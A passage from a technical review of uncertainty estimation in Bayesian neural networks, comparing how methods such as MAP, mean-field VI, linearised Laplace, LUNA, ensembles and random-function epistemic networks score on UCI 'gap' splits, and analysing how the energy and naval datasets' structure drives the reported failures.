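Another possible repair is to bring back some of the uncertainty in the earlier layers. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) approximate the gradients of the earlier weights as linear combinations of the last-layer features. They prove that the resulting variance is never lower than that of an ordinary neural linear model using the same features, and prediction takes about the same amount of computation. However, the corrected features are still linear combinations of the original ones, so if none of the originals bend in the gap, the corrected ones don't either. In that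 case the correction can raise the uncertainty but can't make it peak in the gap.

### Training several heads

The UNA method instead changes how the network learns its features. During training, the network has several output layers, or heads, that share its last hidden layer. Each head is an ordinary linear regression on the features from that layer. The training objective can then favor heads that behave in ways suited to the task.

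LUNA is the version for in-between uncertainty. It trains M heads to fit the data while giving different predictions away from it, by maximising

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{fit}}-\lambda\sum_{i<j}\cos^2\bigl(\nabla_x f_i,\nabla_x f_j\bigr)$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the heads on the training data, minus a penalty on large weights. The second uses the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of heads' gradients with respect to the inputs. For two heads that predict flat prices, the squared cosine is 1 if both predictions rise only with area, since the gradients are parallel, and 0 if one rises only with area and the other only with age, since the gradients are perpendicular. λ sets how much diversity matters relative to fit.

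Two heads that agree at the training points but have different slopes tend to separate away from the data. For them to agree again on the far side of a gap, at least one has to bend inside it, which requires a feature that bends there. The difference between the heads is then a combination of features that is close to zero at the training points but not inside the gap, much like the tent.

After training, LUNA discards the heads and runs Bayesian linear regression on the shared features. The training data barely constrain the weight of the tent-like combination, so the posterior over that weight stays wide and the error bars widen in the gap.

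Validation log-likelihood can't detect this, so LUNA chooses its settings differently. It keeps the runs with the top 10% of validation scores, then picks the settings with the most diverse heads. This rule directly favours in-between uncertainty, but it doesn't determine how wide the error bars should be, which still depends on choices such as λ and the prior on the output weights.

On the cubic problem, LUNA's error bars resembled those of HMC and a GP. A separate experiment tested whether LUNA's features varied in the gap by training them on the outer regions of a curve that wiggles unexpectedly in the middle, freezing them, and refitting only the output weights using data from the gap. LUNA's features fit the wiggles better than those from ordinary training, even when ordinary training had many more features.

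The results on real data are less clear. On five of six gap splits from UCI datasets, LUNA's uncertainty was higher inside the gap than outside by at least one standard deviation across runs. An ordinary ensemble of networks with different random starting weights and no diversity penalty also met this threshold on five of the six.

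## What methods have scored on the UCI gap splits

### The first results

Holding out the middle third of a feature changed the scores only a little on seven of the nine UCI datasets. On the other two, energy and naval, most of the methods that Foong and colleagues tested in 2019 did far worse. The table gives the methods' average test log-likelihoods in nats for networks with one hidden layer, with power and wine as examples of the seven datasets where scores changed little.

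| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap | Power, standard | Power, gap | Wine, standard | Wine, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, ReLU | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 | −2.82 | −2.84 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| MAP, tanh | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 | −2.85 | −2.89 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| MFVI, ReLU | −0.75 | −42.43 | 6.04 | −1,961.52 | −2.82 | −2.88 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
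| MFVI, tanh | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 | −2.86 | −2.88 | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| Full-covariance VI, tanh | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 | −2.88 | −2.88 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 | −2.83 | −2.89 | −0.97 | −0.96 |
| Sampled Laplace, tanh | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 | −3.41 | −3.45 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

On naval, the score of MAP with ReLU units fell from 5.75 on the standard splits to −885.51 on the gap splits. A MAP network predicts the same standard deviation for every input, so we can convert these scores to rough error sizes. If errors on the standard splits are about as large as the network predicts, a score of 5.75 means a standard deviation of about 0.0008 in the units of the output. If the networks trained on the outer regions predict the same standard deviation, a score of −885.51 means typical errors of about 42 standard deviations.

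On the naval dataset, MFVI beat MAP on the standard splits but fell further than MAP on the gap splits, from 6.04 to −1,961.52 nats. Linearised Laplace fell by 22 nats, from 6.40 to −15.66, so it looks good mainly by comparison.

Foong and colleagues' plots compare MFVI with ReLU units to linearised Laplace with tanh units, which exaggerates the difference on naval. Switching MFVI to tanh raised its naval score to −385.33 but lowered its energy score from −42.43 to −100.16. The fairest comparison is probably between MAP and linearised Laplace, both with tanh units, because linearised Laplace keeps the mean prediction of a MAP network and only widens the distribution around it. Linearised Laplace scored 245 nats higher than MAP on naval and 98 higher on energy. Even here the networks were not identical, because the search allowed up to 100 epochs (passes through the training data) for MAP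 and up to 400 for Laplace.

Almost all the evidence against MFVI comes from two datasets, energy and naval. On the other seven, linearised Laplace beat it by an average of only 0.03 nats on the gap splits, with either one or two hidden layers. With one layer, MFVI scored higher on boston, concrete, power and protein, tied on wine, and lost on kin8nm and yacht. It trailed by 0.28 nats on yacht, and its average over the remaining six datasets was slightly higher than that of linearised Laplace.

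The published standard errors also show how many splits went wrong. Suppose k of a dataset's n splits fail equally badly and the rest score near zero. The ratio of the standard error to the size of the average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k(n-1)}}$$

For ReLU MAP on energy, the average is −67.81 with a standard error of 39.06, which is 0.58 times the size of the average. If all failures were equally large, that ratio would correspond to two or three failures in the eight splits. On naval the ratio is 0.21, which would correspond to nine or ten failures in 16 splits. If the failures differ in size, the true numbers are higher. The failure on naval was therefore widespread, while the energy average may depend on very few splits.

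Like sampled Laplace, full-covariance variational inference beat linearised Laplace in the naval gaps, scoring 2.18 with tanh units and −2.01 with ReLU units. On the standard naval splits, sampled Laplace and both versions of full-covariance inference scored about 3 nats below linearised Laplace, so they typically gave the true output about a twentieth of the density that linearised Laplace did. Foong and colleagues suspect that full-covariance inference was hard to optimise, and they ran it with only one hidden layer because training took so long. With two hidden layers, sampled Laplace did worse than linearised Laplace in the naval gaps, scoring −51.99 against −20.76.

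Linearised Laplace was therefore the only method in the study that did well on the standard splits without a catastrophic gap score. The evidence most strongly supports the narrow claim that adding a full-covariance variance to a small tanh network prevents extreme overconfidence on two datasets.

### The same network with different tuning

Later in 2019, Ober and Rasmussen tested MAP networks with the same architecture on the same gap splits and got much less extreme scores. They also ran the networks with fixed settings that a practitioner might choose by intuition. All the networks in this table have one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units.

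| MAP network | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foong and colleagues, grid search | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 |
| Ober and Rasmussen, fixed settings | −0.89 | −238.97 | 4.96 | −271.04 |
| Ober and Rasmussen, tuned | −0.87 | −4.06 | 5.19 | −12.06 |

The three versions score within 0.8 nats of one another on the standard splits. On the naval gap splits, the tuned version scores −12.06, which is higher than the −15.66 that made linearised Laplace look good, although the two studies differed in several ways.

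| | Foong and colleagues | Ober and Rasmussen, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Grid of 12 combinations | 50 iterations of Bayesian optimisation, starting from 10 random ones |
| Prior standard deviation of the weights | 1 or 2 | About 0.08 to 12 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01, with a separate rate for the noise variance |
| Length of training | 20, 40 or 100 epochs | Anything up to about 10,000 gradient steps |
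| Starting noise variance | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Validation set | 10% of the training set | One fifth the size of the training set |

Tuning is the best-supported explanation, because Ober and Rasmussen compared tuned and fixed settings within one study. Tuning raised the gap score from −238.97 to −4.06 on energy and from −271.04 to −12.06 on naval. But it changed the weight penalty, both learning rates and the length of training together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

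Tuning probably helped by raising the noise estimate. Both studies learned a single noise variance per network from the training data, and nothing else widens a MAP network's predictive distribution. Its score can improve only through smaller errors or a larger noise estimate. On the energy gap splits, the average root mean squared error was 2.83 with tuning and 3.97 without. Taking the spread between splits into account, the squared errors were about twice as large without tuning, but the score was 59 times worse. The tuned networks must have learned much more noise on the splits that went wrong.

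Such a network is less certain at every input, including those near its training data, so its milder score isn't evidence of in-between uncertainty. The initial noise variance doesn't explain the difference either, since Ober and Rasmussen used a smaller one.

A larger validation set might also help, because it would make it easier to notice when a noise estimate is too small. This is a guess, since neither study varied the size of the validation set on its own. It is also a guess whether Foong and colleagues' step of returning the validation rows for a final fit helps, since neither study tested that separately.

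MFVI failed more consistently across the two studies. Ober and Rasmussen's one-layer version scored −1,318.01 on naval and −83.48 on energy, and their two-layer version scored −1,090.67 and −11.93. They tuned MAP but not MFVI, so these results don't show whether a wider search would have helped MFVI too.

### When tuning made the gap worse

Ober and Rasmussen mainly studied the neural linear model. One version, the regularised model, learns its features by maximising the marginal likelihood of the training data minus a penalty on large weights. With two layers and tuned settings, it averaged −12,294.53 on the naval dataset, the lowest average in either study.

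The same model scored −365.79 with fixed settings. Tuning had raised its standard naval score from 8.17 to 8.58 but made its gap score 34 times worse. All the validation rows came from the outer regions, so the search did not penalize poor predictions in the gap.

Ober and Rasmussen compared tuned and fixed settings split by split with a rank-based test, and found that tuning significantly improved the regularised model's gap scores across all the datasets. This finding is compatible with the average score because the average depends on a few enormous failures, which a rank-based test could easily miss. The average's standard error is 7,478, which corresponds to at least two or three failed naval splits.

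Another version, called the Bayesian noise model, puts a prior on the noise variance and averages over its possible values while learning the features. The table shows results for the tuned two-layer versions on the naval dataset.

| Two-layer neural linear model | Standard score | Gap RMSE | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | 8.58 | 0.01 | −12,294.53 |
| Bayesian noise, prior fitted by marginal likelihood | 8.61 | 0.01 | −5.84 |

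The standard scores and gap errors don't distinguish these models. A standard score near 8.6 implies a predictive standard deviation of about 0.00005, so an error of 0.01 in the gap would be about 200 standard deviations. The regularised model's gap score is about as bad as this calculation suggests, but the Bayesian noise model must have predicted much wider distributions in the gap.

Ober and Rasmussen added the weight penalty because maximising the marginal likelihood over so many weights tends to push the noise variance towards zero. The penalty evidently wasn't enough on naval. After training, they also averaged over 200 plausible values of the noise and prior variances, but this made no significant difference to the two-layer regularised model's gap scores.

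The Bayesian noise model predicts with a Student t distribution, but this can explain only a small part of its advantage on naval. A Student t has heavier tails than a Gaussian and so penalises large errors less, but this one has at least one degree of freedom per training row, or more than 6,000, which makes it nearly Gaussian. It would still have penalised errors as large as the regularised model's by about 5,000 nats.

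A one-layer Bayesian noise model whose prior settings came from Bayesian optimisation scored −3.78 on the energy gaps and −1.17 on the naval gaps. It beat linearised Laplace on both datasets, on the standard splits as well as the gap splits, but did worse on the concrete, power and yacht gaps. With fixed settings it still scored −3.40 and −1.48, so its success on energy and naval did not depend on tuning. Methods other than linearised Laplace can therefore pass the 2019 test.

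Ober and Rasmussen wrote that the two-layer version had by far the best gap results. Their averages don't clearly support this, since the one-layer version scored higher on six datasets, including energy and naval. The averages also don't clearly separate the results they called catastrophic from the merely poor ones. On energy, they counted one-layer MAP as a catastrophic failure at −4.06, but not a one-layer Bayesian noise model at −3.67, though the standard errors are larger than 1. They based the distinction on the individual splits, whose scores they did not publish.

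With fixed settings, some models also scored very badly on datasets where gaps usually cause little trouble. The two-layer regularised model scored −305.93 on the wine gap splits, but it scored −194.96 on the standard wine splits, so most of that failure is ordinary overfitting. Comparing a method's gap score with its standard score is an easy way to avoid attributing such failures to the gap.

### Follow-up tests from 2020 to 2023

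The next group of tests is history by now, but it shows how much the 2019 scores depended on the set-up.

Antorán and colleagues used gap splits in 2020 to test depth uncertainty networks. These networks can make a prediction after each layer by passing its activations through a shared output block. Training assigns a probability to each depth, and the final prediction is an average over depths, weighted by these probabilities. If the shallow and deep predictions disagree in a gap, the predictive distribution widens there. Each weight has a single value, so one pass through the network is enough for a final prediction.

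They compared the method with four others on all nine datasets. Every network had 100 units per layer and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. For each split, an automated search chose the learning rate, the number of layers (from 1 to 40) and other settings, using validation rows from the outer regions. They then used the chosen settings for a final fit on the whole training set.

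| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth uncertainty network | −1.04 | −10.73 | 4.25 | −16.28 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.98 | −8.10 | 5.43 | −523.86 |
| Ensemble of five | −1.30 | −5.42 | 5.08 | −4.57 |
| MFVI | −1.96 | −9.09 | 3.39 | −15.21 |
| Single network | −1.35 | −15.30 | 4.82 | −60.47 |

MFVI's naval score of −15.21 is about the same as linearised Laplace's in 2019, and far above −1,961.52. MFVI also had the best gap score of the five methods on boston, concrete, wine and yacht. The ensemble was best on energy, naval, power and protein, and dropout was best on kin8nm. Foong and colleagues had designed the benchmark to expose MFVI's weaknesses, but this study's results show little sign of them.

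The reason may be that Antorán and colleagues' MFVI fit the standard splits poorly. It scored 3.39 on standard naval, compared with 6.04 in 2019. By the same rough calculation as before, these scores correspond to standard deviations of about 0.008 and 0.0006. Its root mean squared error in the naval gaps was 0.033, about 4 of the wider standard deviations but 57 of the narrower ones. The wider standard deviation alone could explain most of the difference between the two gap scores.

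One severe failure may also account for most of the average. The standard deviation of MFVI's scores across the 16 naval splits was 43.8, much larger in magnitude than the average. One split near −180 and fifteen near −4 would give about this average and standard deviation.

Dropout's results changed in the opposite direction. Ober and Rasmussen's networks, with one hidden layer and a fixed dropout rate of 5%, scored a poor 3.31 on the standard naval splits and an excellent 2.46 in the gaps. Antorán and colleagues' tuned dropout networks scored 5.43 on the standard splits and −523.86 in the gaps. The tuned networks also made larger errors in the gaps, so narrower predictions were only part of the problem. On energy, Ober and Rasmussen's dropout networks had already scored badly, with −20.71 for one layer and −42.31 for two.

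Across the three studies, methods that fit the naval dataset loosely tend to avoid a collapse on its gap splits. Full-covariance inference, sampled Laplace, the fixed dropout networks and Antorán and colleagues' MFVI all scored below 4 on the standard splits. The methods that fit naval well and still avoid a collapse are more interesting, such as the Bayesian noise models and, to a lesser degree, linearised Laplace and the ensemble.

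Even the ensemble was far from calibrated in the naval gaps, and its log-likelihood of −4.57 is good only compared with scores in the negative hundreds. Antorán and colleagues measured how often outputs landed in the lowest or highest tenth of the predictive distribution, compared with how often they should. On this measure, 0 is perfect and 0.9 means every output landed in the same tail. The ensemble averaged 0.56, the best of the five methods, so most outputs must still have landed in the tails.

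In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues introduced subnetwork inference, which uses a full-covariance approximation for only some of a network's weights. The method first trains an ordinary MAP network and selects the weights with the largest estimated variances. It then fits a linearised Laplace approximation to those weights and keeps the rest fixed. This avoids the huge covariance matrix needed to cover every weight in a large network.

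They tested networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 or 100 units, which have between 600 and 11,200 weights on the wine dataset. For each larger network, they fitted the approximation to the whole network and to subnetworks the size of each smaller network. Within one trained network, the mean predictions are the same for every subnetwork size, and adding weights to the subnetwork can only widen the predictive distribution. Any change in log-likelihood must therefore come from the uncertainty, so this comparison isolates the effect of uncertainty better than most of those above.

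Larger networks usually scored best, even when the subnetwork was only as big as a small network. On the wine and protein gap splits, however, the full approximation on the largest network did not score best. In three of the six combinations of dataset and split type, the score rose abruptly as the subnetwork grew and then levelled off, so a small part of the network seemed to account for most of the useful uncertainty. Daxberger and colleagues plotted these scores but did not tabulate them.

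They used only three datasets, wine, kin8nm and protein, which they describe as tables of increasing size. In the 2019 results, one-layer ReLU MAP had only small losses on these datasets, at most 0.13 nats, when Foong and colleagues replaced the standard splits with gap splits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a subnetwork would have prevented the failures on energy and naval.

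In 2022, *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* used a prior over the weights that depends on how far an input is from the training set. This builds extra uncertainty into the gap from the start, but the amount still has to be checked. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues reproduced the energy failure with two variational methods in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*. A third variational method, iVON, did not fail, so a method's score on energy can't be predicted just from whether it is variational.

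### Random functions as a source of uncertainty

In 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues used gap splits while developing an exploration method for reinforcement learning. In their method, an agent gets a bonus for actions whose value it is uncertain about, so its uncertainty has to stay high where it has collected no data. They estimated uncertainty with epistemic neural networks, which add fixed random functions to trainable networks.

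On the UCI datasets, the procedure works as follows:

1. Draw ten random functions and keep them fixed.
2. For each random function g, train a second network c, the corrector, to cancel it at the training inputs. The loss is the average of (c(x) + g(x))².
3. At a new input, add each corrector to its random function. The standard deviation of the ten results is the uncertainty estimate.
4. Train a separate network on the outputs in the usual way, and use it for the mean prediction.

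At the training inputs, the correctors cancel the random functions and the uncertainty is close to zero. In a gap, there is no training data to make them do this, so the ten results can differ.

Steps 1 to 3 never use the outputs. This isolates how uncertainty spreads away from the data, but it also means the estimate can't adapt to the task. If a feature has no effect on flat prices, the correctors can't learn this, so the uncertainty can still rise in a gap along that feature.

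The result depends heavily on the kind of random function. A common choice is a ReLU network with random weights, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that on a one-dimensional problem such functions were almost straight lines over the range of the data. A corrector that cancels a straight line in two clusters will usually cancel it between them too. In their plots, the uncertainty did collapse between the clusters, and an ordinary ensemble had the same problem.

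Their alternative is a random Fourier function, the sum of 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies and phases. It behaves approximately like a draw from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel whose length scale the user sets. Their input columns run from 0 to 1. With a length scale of 0.25, the function's values at two inputs that differ by 0.25 in one column have a correlation of 0.61. With a length scale of 0.5, the correlation is 0.88, so the function is easier to cancel across a gap.

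They tested this on the same UCI datasets as the 2019 studies except boston, with ten gap splits each. The comparison included an ordinary ensemble of ten networks, each trained on the outputs with random weights on the rows. The table shows the AUROC for using the uncertainty to detect badly predicted rows in the gap, and the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error.

| Source of uncertainty | Mean AUROC | Mean correlation | Energy AUROC | Energy correlation | Naval AUROC | Naval correlation |
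|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.993 | 0.617 |
| Random ReLU networks | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.816 | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.552 |
| Random Fourier functions, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.847 | 0.068 | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| Random Fourier functions, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.856 | 0.114 | 1.000 | 0.646 |

Random ReLU networks were barely better than the ordinary ensemble at detecting badly predicted rows. The Fourier functions were clearly better on average, especially on the power dataset, where the AUROC rose from 0.557 for the ensemble to 0.907 with the shorter length scale. On kin8nm, no method in the table scored an AUROC above 0.603.

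The shorter length scale had the highest mean AUROC of all the settings tested, which included length scales of up to 4. It was also the shortest they tried, so an even shorter one might have done better. But they compared the length scales on the gap rows themselves, so a user who had to choose one in advance might not do as well.

On energy, the ordinary ensemble was best on both measures. Energy and yacht together account for about four fifths of its lead in mean correlation over the Fourier functions with the shorter length scale. The ensemble learns from the outputs, which may help it identify where its errors are likely to be large. The Fourier version responds mainly to distance from the training inputs, so it can separate the gap from the outer regions without identifying which rows in the gap are hardest to predict. Power is an extreme case, with a high AUROC but a correlation of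 only 0.015.

The correlations use errors measured against a network trained on the full dataset. If that network tends to make the same mistakes as the models under test, the measured errors will be too small. The AUROC uses the recorded outputs instead, but which rows count as badly predicted depends on a model's mean predictions. These differ between the ordinary ensemble and the epistemic networks.

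Naval was the hardest dataset in 2019, but here every method in the table detects nearly all of its badly predicted rows. Both results can hold because AUROC and correlation ignore the scale of the standard deviations, which can be far too small even if their ranking is right. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did not report log-likelihoods on these splits, so we can't tell whether any of the four methods would have avoided the collapse seen with MAP and MFVI in 2019.

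## Which feature is cut, and whether a gap really opens

The energy and naval datasets produced most of the catastrophic gap scores, while the same procedure barely changed the scores on most other datasets. The difference may come partly from the data itself. Cutting a feature with many distinct values always removes a range of those values from the training data, but the held-out rows can still be about as close to the training data as ordinary test rows. The feature may also have no effect on the output.

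### Gaps in one feature and in the full input space

Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution. A gap split on the first feature, x₁, removes the rows where |x₁| is below 0.43. What happens to the second feature, x₂, depends on the correlation ρ between them. Among rows with x₂ = 0, x₁ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so the share of these rows that stay in the training data is

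$$2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.43}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Correlation | Share of rows at x₂ = 0 that remain for training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the rows lie almost on a diagonal line, so the cut removes the middle values of both features and leaves the training data in two separate clusters. At a correlation of 0, the cut removes a third of the rows at every value of x₂, so x₂ keeps its full range. The strip around x₁ = 0 is still empty, but every held-out row has training rows on both sides with similar values of x₂.

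As the number of independent features grows, the empty strip has less effect on the distance from a test row to its nearest training row. The next table gives the median distance from a test row at the centre of the data to the nearest of 1,000 training rows under each kind of split. All features are independent standard normals.

| Features | Random training rows | Gap split on one feature | Increase |
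|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 2.02 | 0.09 |

For a held-out row near the middle of the band, the gap makes the nearest training row hundreds of times more distant when the data has one feature. With 16 features, the gap increases that distance by about 5%, because the other 15 features already put every row far from its neighbours. The cut usually affects other held-out rows less, because most of them are nearer the edge of the band.

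A gap can also exist without showing up in any single feature. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained models on inputs between 1 and 2 units from the origin. With two features, the data form a ring around an empty disc, yet each feature has values throughout the range from −2 to 2. No gap split produces a hole like this. Every method except Monte Carlo dropout closely matched a Gaussian process in the hole when there was one feature, but only LUNA, which trains several diverse heads, stayed close with three. In the three-feature case, the ordinary neural linear model's uncertainty collapsed, and the ensembles' was noisy and far too high.

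Real datasets fall between these cases. When Lorsung cut the concrete dataset by cement content and plotted the predictions against cement, uncertainty clearly rose in the held-out band. Plotted against water content, the same predictions had higher uncertainty at some points, but with no clear pattern.

### Features that do not matter

Distance only matters along features that affect the output. In another of Lorsung's examples, the output is the cube of the first of two inputs. A Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel became uncertain wherever data were missing. With a kernel that treated the second input as irrelevant, its uncertainty stayed constant along that input, as it should.

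A Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each feature can learn from data a long length scale for an irrelevant feature. In the earlier example with observations at −1 and 1, the standard deviation in the middle was 0.59 for a length scale of 1. For a length scale of 10, it is 0.007. If the output doesn't depend on the cut feature, the second model's low uncertainty is justified, and an unchanged score in the band is not a failure.

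Conversely, if only the cut feature matters and a model has learned to ignore the other 15, the gap is as wide for that model as it would be if the cut feature were the only input. The distances in the table above treat all features as equally important, so they can hide a real gap or suggest one that makes no difference.

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* cuts only features that correlate strongly with the output. This is a sensible first filter, but it can miss relevant features. If the output is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, their correlation is zero even though x determines the output completely. The filter can also select a feature that correlates with the output only because it correlates with another feature. For example, the number of rooms in a flat may predict its price mainly through floor area,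 so a model that already has the area may lose little when the middle room counts are missing.

### Scores inside and outside the band

The UNA paper made six such cuts, one on the yacht dataset, two on concrete and three on boston. The table gives average test log-likelihoods over ten runs, both for reserved outer rows and for rows in the band.

| Cut | GP, outside | GP, inside | Dropout, outside | Dropout, inside | Neural linear, outside | Neural linear, inside |
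|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, Froude number | −1.76 | −1.56 | −1.13 | −32.49 | −1.29 | −1.45 |
| Concrete, cement | −3.18 | −3.17 | −2.94 | −3.54 | −3.15 | −3.71 |
| Concrete, superplasticiser | −3.19 | −3.40 | −2.96 | −3.71 | −2.97 | −4.29 |
| Boston, rooms per dwelling | −2.53 | −2.60 | −2.59 | −2.52 | −2.56 | −2.58 |
| Boston, lower-status population | −2.62 | −2.61 | −2.59 | −2.69 | −2.82 | −2.79 |
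| Boston, pupil–teacher ratio | −2.63 | −2.63 | −2.59 | −2.58 | −2.73 | −2.72 |

Dropout fails most clearly on the yacht dataset, where the models predict a hull's resistance from inputs that include the Froude number, the boat's speed relative to the length of its hull. Dropout had the best score of the three methods outside the band and by far the worst inside it. Its root mean squared error rose from 0.89 outside the band to 6.78 inside it, while its average epistemic standard deviation, which Lorsung reports for the same experiment, fell from 1.61 to 0.75. Its typical error in the band was about nine times its epistemic standard deviation. The Gaussian process's epistemic standard deviation rose from 0.94 to 1.59, close to its error of 1.37 in the band.

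The held-out band was not hard to predict. An ordinary ensemble had an error of 0.40 inside it and 0.84 outside, probably because resistance climbs steeply at the highest speeds, which lie outside the band. Dropout's failure must therefore come from the method or its tuning. But all ten runs use the same held-out band, so this is evidence about only one gap.

On boston, no score in the table changes by more than 0.10 nats between the outer regions and the band. The one large change on boston is outside the table: on the pupil–teacher split, the score for mean-field variational inference fell from −3.49 in the outer regions to −8.14 in the band. Its error in the outer regions was 9.2, against about 3.5 for most other methods, so that network had fitted its training data badly.

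All nine methods gave lower uncertainty inside the boston rooms band than outside it, by 6% to 16% on average. Lorsung calls this a failure to detect the gap and attributes it to two things. The band is only about 0.5 rooms wide in a range of 6, and the output changes steeply there. But the lower uncertainty may be correct, because the band contains typical dwellings, which may have many close neighbours along the other 12 features, while the outer regions include the unusual ones.

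### Energy: 768 buildings in 12 shapes

The energy dataset comes from a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings. It combines 12 building shapes with four orientations and 16 window designs, giving 768 rows. Each feature therefore has only a few distinct values, and many rows share each value.

The held-out band is rows 257 to 512 after sorting. The table shows how many values of the cut feature disappear completely from the training data.

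| Cut feature | Distinct values | Values missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Relative compactness | 12 | 4 |
| Surface area | 12 | 4 |
| Wall area | 7 | 1 |
| Roof area | 4 | 0 |
| Overall height | 2 | 0 |
| Orientation | 4 | 0 |
| Glazing area | 4 | 0 |
| Glazing distribution | 6 | 1 |

In four of the eight splits, every value of the cut feature still appears in the training data. Overall height is the extreme case, since every building is either 3.5 or 7 metres tall, with 384 rows of each. The held-out band takes 128 rows from each group, leaving 256 of each for training. Glazing area comes closer to a gap, because only 16 of the 240 rows with the value 0.25 remain in training. Orientation and glazing distribution are numeric codes for directions and layouts, so their "middle" has no physical meaning.

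If the tester shuffles the rows first, the height split is a random split with a larger test set. But the distributed file starts with buildings that have no windows and ends with those that have the most glass. A sort that keeps tied rows in file order puts all 120 short buildings with the largest glazing area in the test set, along with all 24 tall buildings that have no windows. The training data then contain both heights and all four glazing areas, but not these combinations. So the split can create a gap in height and glazing together, even though it creates none in height alone, only because of how the sort orders tied rows.

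The compactness and surface area splits both open a real gap, but it is the same one. All the buildings have the same volume, and compactness is calculated from volume and surface area, so sorting by one reverses the order of the other. Both splits hold out the same four shapes and the same 256 rows. These shapes lie where the height changes from 7 to 3.5 metres, which could make them hard to predict from the others.

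The published standard errors suggest that at least two or three of the eight energy splits failed badly for MAP with ReLU units. This duplicated gap could account for two of them, but that is a guess, because Foong and colleagues' averages don't show which splits failed.

### Naval: nine speeds and two constant columns

The naval dataset comes from a simulator of a ship's gas turbine. Its 11,934 rows combine nine ship speeds with 51 levels of compressor wear and 26 levels of turbine wear. A model has to predict the compressor's wear from readings such as torque, temperature, pressure and fuel flow.

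Wu and colleagues list 16 input columns, while Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026), in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, count 14. The counts probably differ because two columns, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, have the same value in every row. These columns carry no information, but a benchmark with one split per column still gives each of them a split.

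Sorting by a constant column leaves every row tied, so the "middle third" depends only on the sorting routine and the order of rows in the file. In the distributed file, compressor wear changes most slowly from row to row. If the sort preserves that order, the held-out band consists of the middle 17 of the 51 wear levels. The split would then be based on compressor wear, which is an output, although a gap split is supposed to ignore outputs. If the rows are shuffled first, the same cut gives an ordinary random test set.

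The other columns depend strongly on one another. The torque readings for the two propellers are identical, so those two splits hold out the same rows apart from ties. Speed and control lever position each have nine values that match one to one, so splitting on either holds out the three middle speeds of 12, 15 and 18 knots. Nearly all the other readings rise with speed, so their bands must contain many of the same rows. The 16 naval splits are therefore much closer to one test repeated many times than to 16 separate tests, which may be why so many of them seemed to fail together in 2019.

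The gap in speed is also hard to predict across. Wear changes the readings slightly at a fixed speed, and a model has to learn what those small changes mean. At a speed missing from its training data, the model must first estimate the normal readings, and a small error in that estimate can look like a large change in wear.

The energy and naval datasets are both simulated, so their outputs contain almost no random noise. This is probably why networks that fit them well predict such small standard deviations. On a noisy dataset such as wine, an error of the same relative size would worsen the score much less.

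### Interpolation or extrapolation

Predicting a held-out band is always interpolation along the cut feature, because the band lies between two outer regions, but it may not be interpolation in the full input space.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses a definition based on the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training inputs. A new input x lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the training inputs:

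$$x=\sum_i \lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Predicting inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation.

In the table of 12 flats, the area split holds out C, F, I and L. F, I and L lie inside the hull of the eight training flats, but C lies outside it, even though its area is between those of K and B. C has an area of 52 m² and is two years old, while any weighted average of the training flats that comes to 52 m² is at least 3.9 years old. One split can therefore test both interpolation and extrapolation.

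With more features, a new point has more directions in which to fall outside the convex hull of the training data. The chance of this depends on how many directions the data vary in, which can be far fewer than the number of columns. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* argues that with realistic amounts of data, new high-dimensional points almost never lie in the hull.

Yadav and colleagues measured this for random test points on eight UCI datasets. They first reduced each dataset to the principal directions that account for 99% of the variance in the training inputs.

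| Dataset | Random test points inside the hull |
|---|---|
| naval | 99.6% |
| protein | 98.0% |
| power | 97.4% |
| yacht | 83.2% |
| energy | 82.3% |
| concrete | 63.5% |
| kin8nm | 51.5% |
| wine | 46.0% |

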